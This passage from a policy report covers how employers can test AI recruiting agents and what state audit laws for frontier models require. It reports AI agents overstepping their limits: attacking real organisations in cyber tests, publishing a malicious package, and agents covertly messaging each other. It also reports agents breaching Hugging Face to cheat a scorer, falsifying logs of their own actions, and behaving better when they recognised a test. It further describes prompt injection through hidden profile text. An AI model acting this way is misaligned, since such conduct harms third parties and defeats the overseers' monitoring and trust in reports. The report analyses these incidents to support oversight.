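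Harms that don't come from a decision about a person mostly fall outside state assessment requirements. If someone hides an instruction in an online profile, the agent might obey it and send the whole list of candidates to a stranger. The leak would harm hundreds of people, even though the agent hadn't decided anything about them. A California risk assessment should consider such a leak, but only if something else triggers the assessment. Colorado's act doesn't cover it, and other laws, such as those on data breaches, mostly apply only after a leak has happened. An unauthorised $9,000 advertising bill harms only the employer, so the state has little reason to intervene, but the employer will still want to assess the risk.

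It's also possible that nobody owes the employer any documentation. Suppose the employer connects a general-purpose agent to its own email and database and tells it to recruit. Colorado doesn't treat a company as a developer if it builds a system for internal use and doesn't offer it to others. The agent's maker may not be a developer either, like the general-purpose model makers mentioned earlier. The employer still owes candidates notices and human review, but it must work out the agent's limitations itself.

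### Long tasks and rare failures

One candidate's path from the first search to the written-up interview could easily take 100 steps, counting each question as a step. If the agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 100 right is

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

About 79 of the 200 people interviewed would experience at least one error. To get 95% of candidates through without an error, the agent would need to be about 99.95% accurate at each step. A vendor that advertises "99.5% accuracy" may be reporting accuracy per step, while the employer cares about how often a candidate gets through every step without an error.

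Many errors don't matter or get fixed. If the agent corrects half its errors before they do harm, 78% of paths end well. Errors also tend to cluster. The same average of 0.5% per step could mean that 190 candidates have no errors and the other ten have ten each. The share of clean paths would then be 95% rather than 61%, but those ten candidates might all be people with a stammer whom the agent keeps interrupting. The employer therefore needs to report which candidates had errors as well as how many paths were clean.

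Suppose the employer runs 300 trials and sees no serious failure. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a failure rate of about 1% is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence. If the employer interviews 200 people for each of 12 vacancies a year, a 1% rate could affect 24 people a year. The employer would need 3,000 trials without a serious failure to rule out a rate above one in 1,000 at the same confidence level, and 30,000 to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

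Even a large number of trials provides little evidence about conditions the trials left out. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 300 runs would have had only about a 1% chance of including any of the six.

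A different cybersecurity test produced a very different failure rate, 21%. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Even at that rate, a tester who did only five runs would have about a 31% chance of seeing no such actions. The models and set-ups differed, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. An employer should report a failure rate together with the model, tools and task that produced it.

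### What hiring studies have tested

Published audits of language models in hiring mostly examine a single step. In a 2024 audit, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan changed the names on résumés and had language models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%. In another 2024 audit, Johann Gaebler and colleagues had models rate applications for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and sex. Vendors have since replaced the models in both studies, but the method can still be used to test the recruiting agent's ranking step.

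Paired testing works badly for interviews conducted by an AI agent. An auditor can submit identical résumés under different names, but two actors with the same script will soon get different follow-up questions and have to improvise. The auditor would need to run many calls for each pair of identities, set rules for what each actor may say, and compare average scores instead of individual ones.

The best evidence for using AI agents to interview job applicants comes from a field experiment that Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel published in 2025. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Applicants whom the AI interviewed received 12% more job offers, and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days. The random assignment and the inclusion of outcomes after hiring make this strong evidence. But human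 recruiters evaluated every interview and made every decision, so the experiment supports using an agent to conduct interviews but not to rank applicants.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. So length alone doesn't put a recruiting task beyond today's agents. But a model still fails half the tasks at its time horizon, and an employer wouldn't accept that failure rate from a recruiter.

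METR's tasks also mostly involve software, where a program can often check the result. Models did worse when the work needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found no use for any of the evaluations models designed for them, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a caller would stay patient with an angry customer seems closer to those tasks than to coding. An employer shouldn't infer from an agent's coding results that it can judge an interview.

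The rapid improvement of agents is also a problem for assessments. At the current rate METR reports, their time horizon would double ten times in the three years California allows between reviews. An employer that keeps its agent up to date will almost certainly make a material change to it much sooner.

### What Anthropic's incidents imply

Anthropic's September account covers four incidents in cybersecurity tests, including the one in which the agent couldn't abort. Claude's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

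In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. A recruiting agent won't normally have instructions to break into anything, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But a recruiting agent could easily confuse two people with the same name, and the employer can test for that.

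Anthropic's own audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its scope. UK AISI accidentally gave the model an impossible task when a test was misconfigured, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation system. The employer should therefore include tasks that the agent can't properly complete, such as filling a vacancy for which nobody in the database qualifies. A good recruiting agent would report that it had found nobody rather than invent experience for the closest candidate.

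The incidents also show why one good run proves little. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the model from points within that run, it usually continued the attack.

The employer shouldn't rely on the agent's explanations either. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the incident because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. In later tests, monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught such behaviour. So the employer should log the agent's actions in full and treat its stated reasons as separate, weaker evidence.

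### When the agent recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. If the model then behaves better than it would in actual use, the test results would understate the risk. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases before its release, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

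A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't always act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audits. A reviewer with access to the model's internal workings found that it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much behaviour changes, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can tell how far to discount a good result.

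A small, easily copied experiment suggests how to measure whether agents behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could cheat on, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1 cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. The main comparison used one artificial task and peralice calls the work very tentative, so the size of the drop may differ in other settings.

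Suppose the employer runs its agent 200 times with a similar line and 200 times without it. The agent breaks a rule in 12 of the labelled runs (6%) and 30 of the others (15%). A two-proportion test gives a z of about 2.9, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the employer should base its risk estimate on the 15% rate. Equal rates would have been only mildly reassuring, because the agent might have recognised both sets as tests.

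Test awareness also makes better results from newer models harder to interpret. When Anthropic replicated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of better training or because they recognise the test. Both explanations could be partly right.

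An agent's bad behaviour in a test counts even if the agent thinks the situation isn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AISI study, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If an agent leaks a list of candidates during testing, the vendor shouldn't be able to dismiss the leak because the agent "knew it was a test".

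### A minimum evidence file

The employer could begin with ten runs on each of 30 old vacancies. Before the runs, it should list the serious failures, such as inventing a wage, contacting a current employer or asking about children. It should also record whether the agent finished the job and whether repeated runs produced similar shortlists. If two top-20 lists for the same vacancy share only eight names, the ranking is partly luck. Testing whether the ranking predicts job performance still requires the kind of study described for the screener. The 300 runs are also less informative than single runs on 300 different vacancies would be, because a problem that arises only in night-shift jobs won't appear if none of the 30 vacancies has a night shift.

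Tests should resemble ordinary work, using the normal customer account, the agent's real instructions and tools, and plausible candidates instead of "Test Applicant 1". Paid volunteers can answer the calls, including people with strong accents, poor telephone lines or a speech impairment. Some should interrupt, change their minds or try to persuade the agent to reveal other candidates' details. Goyal and colleagues found that an outside auditor may need deeper access to the model to detect a vendor's manipulation, but the employer can run all of these tests without that access.

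The employer should then widen the agent's permissions in stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on old vacancies in a closed copy of the system | No serious failure in 300 runs |
| 2 | Search for a live vacancy and draft messages; the recruiter approves each one | The recruiter finds no invented facts in 600 drafts |
| 3 | Send up to 50 messages a day and interview people who agree | The recruiter hears 40 random recordings; the ratios at each stage look acceptable |
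| 4 | Run a vacancy; the recruiter still approves rejections and spending over $200 | Regular monitoring, with a return to stage 2 after a serious failure |

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is surely right that an agent's potential for harm grows with its access, so expanding that access in stages limits the damage from anything the trials missed. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes similar caution in the institute's own work. After the Mythos 5 incident, the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. It then restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of them.

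Incident records should include near misses, such as a letter that the recruiter caught before it went out. Each record should keep the original log, list the people affected and separate what happened from the explanation, which may change. The employer should then search its older logs for the same fault. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs with internet access, in which it later found the fourth incident. Its wider search covered about 481 million transcripts.

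Finally, the file must be updated when the product changes. Colorado requires vendors to announce *material updates*, which include changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect the outputs in a relevant way. Vendors won't announce changes that the employer makes itself, such as connecting the agent to a new tool, so the employer needs its own list of changes that require a retest. If the model changes, the employer should retest the agent in the closed system. Sixty runs there without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 5%, which is enough to catch a disastrous update but not to renew the claim of 1%.

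### Cost and false assurance

Testing on this scale is expensive. If each run costs $100 in computing and staff time, 300 runs cost $30,000, and repeating them after six model changes a year costs another $180,000, enough for the employer to hire human recruiters instead. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and soaring computing costs are also putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate the most capable models.

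Vendors and employers could share the cost of testing. The vendor could run the 300 trials for each new model and give every customer the results, and the employer would then run perhaps 30 with its own tools and instructions. The employer can also save money by limiting what the agent can do. For example, an agent that can't send email doesn't need email trials. An employer that can't afford to test an agent with the power to reject people should leave rejections to the recruiter.

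The objection that testing can give false assurance is harder to answer. A manager may read a file of 300 clean runs as proof that the agent is safe, even though the agent may have recognised that it was being tested, the serious failure may be rarer than one in 300, and next month's model may behave differently. Anthropic's audits missed the problem even though the company has far more expertise and computing power than any call centre.

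This is a good reason to rely less on predictions of the agent's behaviour and more on controls that work however it behaves. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The employer can test a control by trying to charge $501 to a card with a $500 limit, or to send a 51st message through an email system limited to 50, and the result doesn't depend on whether the agent recognises a test.

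Controls of this kind can't prevent every harm. A card limit, for example, won't stop an agent from asking women harder questions than men. To detect that, the employer still needs the ratios at each stage, the recordings and someone with time to listen to them.

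## What state audits of frontier models examine

The employer's recruiting agent probably runs on a general-purpose model that another company trained. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the companies that train the largest such models, and Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors. None of the three laws covers whether a model ranks women fairly.

The three state laws deal with *catastrophic risk*, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded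 the control of its developer or user.

### The three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first and was the model for the others. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text with one very close to California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026.

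All three states set the computing threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training calculations, including any later training. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ calculations for the original training and 2 × 10²⁵ to improve the model afterwards, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

Most of the duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller developer must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue therefore has few duties, however capable its models are.

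A large developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become dangerous, the safeguards the developer then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the risks of using the model inside the company. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

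| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how it "handles" each topic | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
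| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

The New York date comes from the current codified text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). In all three states, a developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

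### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Section 10 contains the duties on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported incidents on time.

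The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and it may restrict notes and copies. The act doesn't mention access to the model. "Materials" more naturally describes documents and logs than a working model, though an auditor could argue that rerunning some of the tests is the only way to tell whether published results are misleading.

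The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did when their auditors reported false pollution figures. The act sets no waiting period before an auditor's staff can take jobs with the developer. Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety, but the act doesn't create a register of auditors like California's.

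The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe and explain any material deviations. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework. It must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The description of the information could be the most useful part for outsiders, because it would show whether the auditor read test logs or only policy documents.

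Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must normally describe the kind of material removed and why. The attorney general and the emergency management agency can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. Enforcers may therefore have to decide whether to sue before reading the whole audit.

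### Three things an auditor could confirm

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to add certain safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 60%.

An auditor could confirm that the framework exists and covers the ten topics by reading the developer's website, which anyone could do. To confirm that the developer follows the framework, the auditor needs the test logs, the record of the release decision, and evidence that the safeguards were running on the day of release.

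It is much harder to confirm that the remaining risk is acceptable. The auditor would have to judge whether 60% is a sensible threshold and whether the test shows what a determined attacker could get out of the model. A developer whose model scores 58% can release it without the safeguards and still follow its framework, even if the model is already dangerous. Somebody must also decide how much danger the public should tolerate in return for the model's benefits, and an auditor has no special authority to decide that.

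| What an auditor could confirm | California and New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has a framework | A legal duty, but no auditor has to confirm it | The auditor checks |
| The developer follows it | A legal duty, but no auditor has to confirm it | The auditor checks for substantial compliance |
| The risk is acceptable | No such duty | No such duty, though the auditor may come close to the question |

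The auditor may come close to judging the risk itself because section 10 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer says its new model poses very low risk, the auditor can hardly confirm compliance without examining the evidence for that claim. But the ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The auditor therefore only has to find that the developer could reasonably have believed the risk was low, not that the risk is low.

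METR (2026) is an outside review, not required by any state law, of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR assessed the argument itself rather than whether Anthropic had followed its own procedures. It published an original and an updated review, and promised another if Anthropic's final changes affected its opinion.

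### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose labelling each audit with one of four *AI Assurance Levels*, so that readers know how much to rely on it.

| Level | Time and cost | Evidence | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of several versions of one system through an outside connection; some internal documents; the company's written statements | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the company doesn't mention; abilities that only expert testing brings out |
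| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; constant monitoring; a full account of computing power; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
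| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon.

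At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might reproduce the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure. The auditor would also check whether models deliberately underperform in tests and whether the model under audit is the one customers are using.

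Under the Illinois act, auditors assess whether a developer followed its framework. Doing this properly takes level 2 evidence, because a level 1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. The act doesn't set a level, however. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and frontier AI has few of these so far. An auditor might spend three weeks reading documents and interviewing managers, run no tests, and still report substantial compliance.

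A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue only 0.2% of that revenue, so cost is a weak justification for a superficial audit. But the maximum penalty for skipping the audit the first time is also $1 million, so a developer has little financial reason to buy a good one.

A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. In Illinois, an audit signed in March can still be a developer's most recent audit after the developer releases a new model in June.

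### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows what outsiders can learn when they have unusually good access and a narrow set of questions. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave each other messages and files, and sent more than 70,000 of them. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it. OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked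 Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The three visitors agreed to come for two days but spent six days there over three visits, because they kept finding gaps in their data and OpenAI kept supplying more.

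The team first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simpler search for any use of the message board. To see what was still missing, the team drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. An auditor who suspects that a company has handed over only its best records could use the same check.

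The agreement limited the team to seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The team could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the planned fixes would work. A regulator would probably care most about these four questions. The result is a careful history of the incident, but it contains little information about how well OpenAI manages its risks.

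The team couldn't query the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down and barred its own researchers from using. OpenAI had a right to redact, but that right didn't cover the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report had contained more than 100. The published report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Illinois should adopt this practice because it lets readers learn from the auditor, rather than the company, whether the redactions matter.

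The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on that model, and the team couldn't rule out that it had misled them. METR took no payment, but the analysis used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, as much as a whole level 1 audit might cost.

METR also discloses that it depends on good relations with AI companies. It worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and this affected its judgement about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. This dependence is a strong argument for compulsory audits, since a company that disliked one report couldn't refuse the next audit.

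### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Goyal and colleagues write that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if there are more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Nobody has reported such harm at Hugging Face.

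The definition also includes a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

That part of the definition fits the facts more closely than Goyal and colleagues suggest. The agents worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This happened during an evaluation, but the evaluation was designed to make the agents attack its target software, not tamper with records or attack another company. California could therefore argue that the exception for evaluations doesn't apply. It would still have to show that catastrophic risk had increased, and OpenAI could reply that the falsified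 passages were minor experiments aimed at the scorer. OpenAI may well have had no duty to report, but that is arguable.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have settled the matter. The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident or has good reason to believe it happened, so a company with poor monitoring can report a week late without missing a deadline. A clearer rule would require developers to report whenever their model enters someone else's system without permission, even during a test.

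### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies before anything has gone wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. Two of the companies have since made longer arrangements.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI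 can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic's arrangement seems better for finding problems nobody thought to ask about, because someone with an employee's access may come across them by accident. An agreed scope can exclude awkward questions, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's arrangement involves four organisations with different skills, so it depends less on the judgement of any one of them. Goyal and colleagues describe a wider trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access.

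Anthropic compared its METR evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't end the arrangement or redact what they tell their agency. Embedded evaluators don't have to sign an opinion on whether the developer complied with the law, so a developer would still need an Illinois auditor. The auditor could use the evaluators' findings as evidence.

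### Passing results to employers

An employer whose screening tool or agent runs on a frontier model currently gets little help from these laws. The developer's release report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions, so the employer might learn that the developer forbids using it for hiring decisions. The report doesn't have to give an error rate for any ordinary task.

Some of the tests that developers run would still be useful to an employer.

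| Developer's test | How it would help the employer | What the employer must still test |
|---|---|---|
| How often an agent takes actions that nobody authorised | A first estimate of the risk | The agent with the employer's own tools and permissions |
| How often hidden text in a document takes over the model | Whether to let the agent read strangers' profiles | The employer's own filters |
| Whether the model acts differently when it suspects a test | How far to trust clean results from the employer's trials | Labelled and unlabelled runs on its own tasks |
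| Whether scores change when only the name on a résumé changes | A warning of possible bias | Impact ratios for its own applicants at its own cut-off |

This division of work fits the experiments by Goyal and colleagues described earlier. The employer has the decision records needed to measure gaps between groups, and the developer's auditor is much more likely to have the deeper access that helps detect altered answers and lies. A combined audit would probably do one of these jobs badly.

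The developer could instead pass on a single page for each model version, listing the tests, their dates and settings, the number of runs and failures, and who checked them. Illinois will require the summaries in release reports to be machine-readable, so a screener vendor's software could detect a new version and prompt the employer to retest.

The developer's figures will often understate the risk for a particular employer. Suppose an agent took an unauthorised action in 2 of the developer's 2,000 runs (0.1%) and in 3 of the employer's 60 (5%). The employer's sample is small, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, well above the developer's figure. Connecting the agent to a company inbox may have created a risk that the developer never tested.

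A vendor might also advertise that its screener uses "a model audited under Illinois law". The claim could be true and still be no evidence that the screener treats older applicants fairly, so the page should state which risks the auditor examined. Developers may resist sharing bias results in particular, because a customer's lawyer could later use them to show that the developer knew about a problem. A legislature could start by requiring developers to share only existing results.

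### State, federal or voluntary audits

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move from documents written by developers to independent verification. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check "their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. They also argue that publication isn't enough, because many important details are properly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for a week, which suggests that even an honest company can't always give a reliable account of its own models. A state can also act while Congress is still considering bills, some of which would require audits too.

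The three states' laws on frontier models use the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly the same list of framework topics. A developer that meets the strictest version of each duty will mostly comply with all three. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork", a common argument for a single federal law, but this overlap makes the argument weaker for frontier models than for hiring tools.

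The need for expertise is a better argument for federal audits. Few state emergency agencies employ people who can judge a test of biological-weapons knowledge, and some of the relevant intelligence is secret. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues think that level 4 audits would probably need government involvement. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state act if the state has designated that standard as equivalent, which it can do only if the standard requires independent audits at least as strict as the act's. Congress could still pre-empt the state act with a weaker law.

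The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That speed is a good reason not to write particular tests into a statute. It is a weaker objection to Illinois's law, which requires a yearly audit but lets the auditor choose the method.

Voluntary audits can sometimes be more thorough than compulsory ones. OpenAI let the investigators return twice, raised their computing limits and made nine researchers available to them. A company that dislikes a compulsory auditor might send everything through its lawyers and supply only what is "reasonably necessary". But a company with something serious to hide is unlikely to invite auditors at all. Compulsory audits could set a minimum for every large developer, and more open companies could offer more.

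### Developers who write their own standards

These laws let the developer choose the tests and thresholds in its framework, whoever does the audit. Because the state can fine developers for breaking their promises, they have a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every model for at least 14 days before release, and another promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate". If both give outside experts 13 days, only the first has broken its promise.

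This resembles what Edelman found among employers, who helped create the standard that courts later used to judge them. Publication offers some protection, because journalists and researchers can compare frameworks and criticize the vague ones. New York's requirement to describe the framework "in detail" may also help. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a developer raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change at the end of the month.

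Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of only confirming the company's. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The non-profit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many people qualified to write those standards have worked for the developers or may want to, so the non-profit would need its own conflict-of-interest rules.

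The auditor's recommendations now have to cover only how the developer can ensure compliance. A smaller change Illinois could make sooner is to also ask the auditor to identify, for each threshold in the framework, a test result that would have stopped the last release. The auditor could do this without deciding how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and readers would quickly see which frameworks contain no such result.
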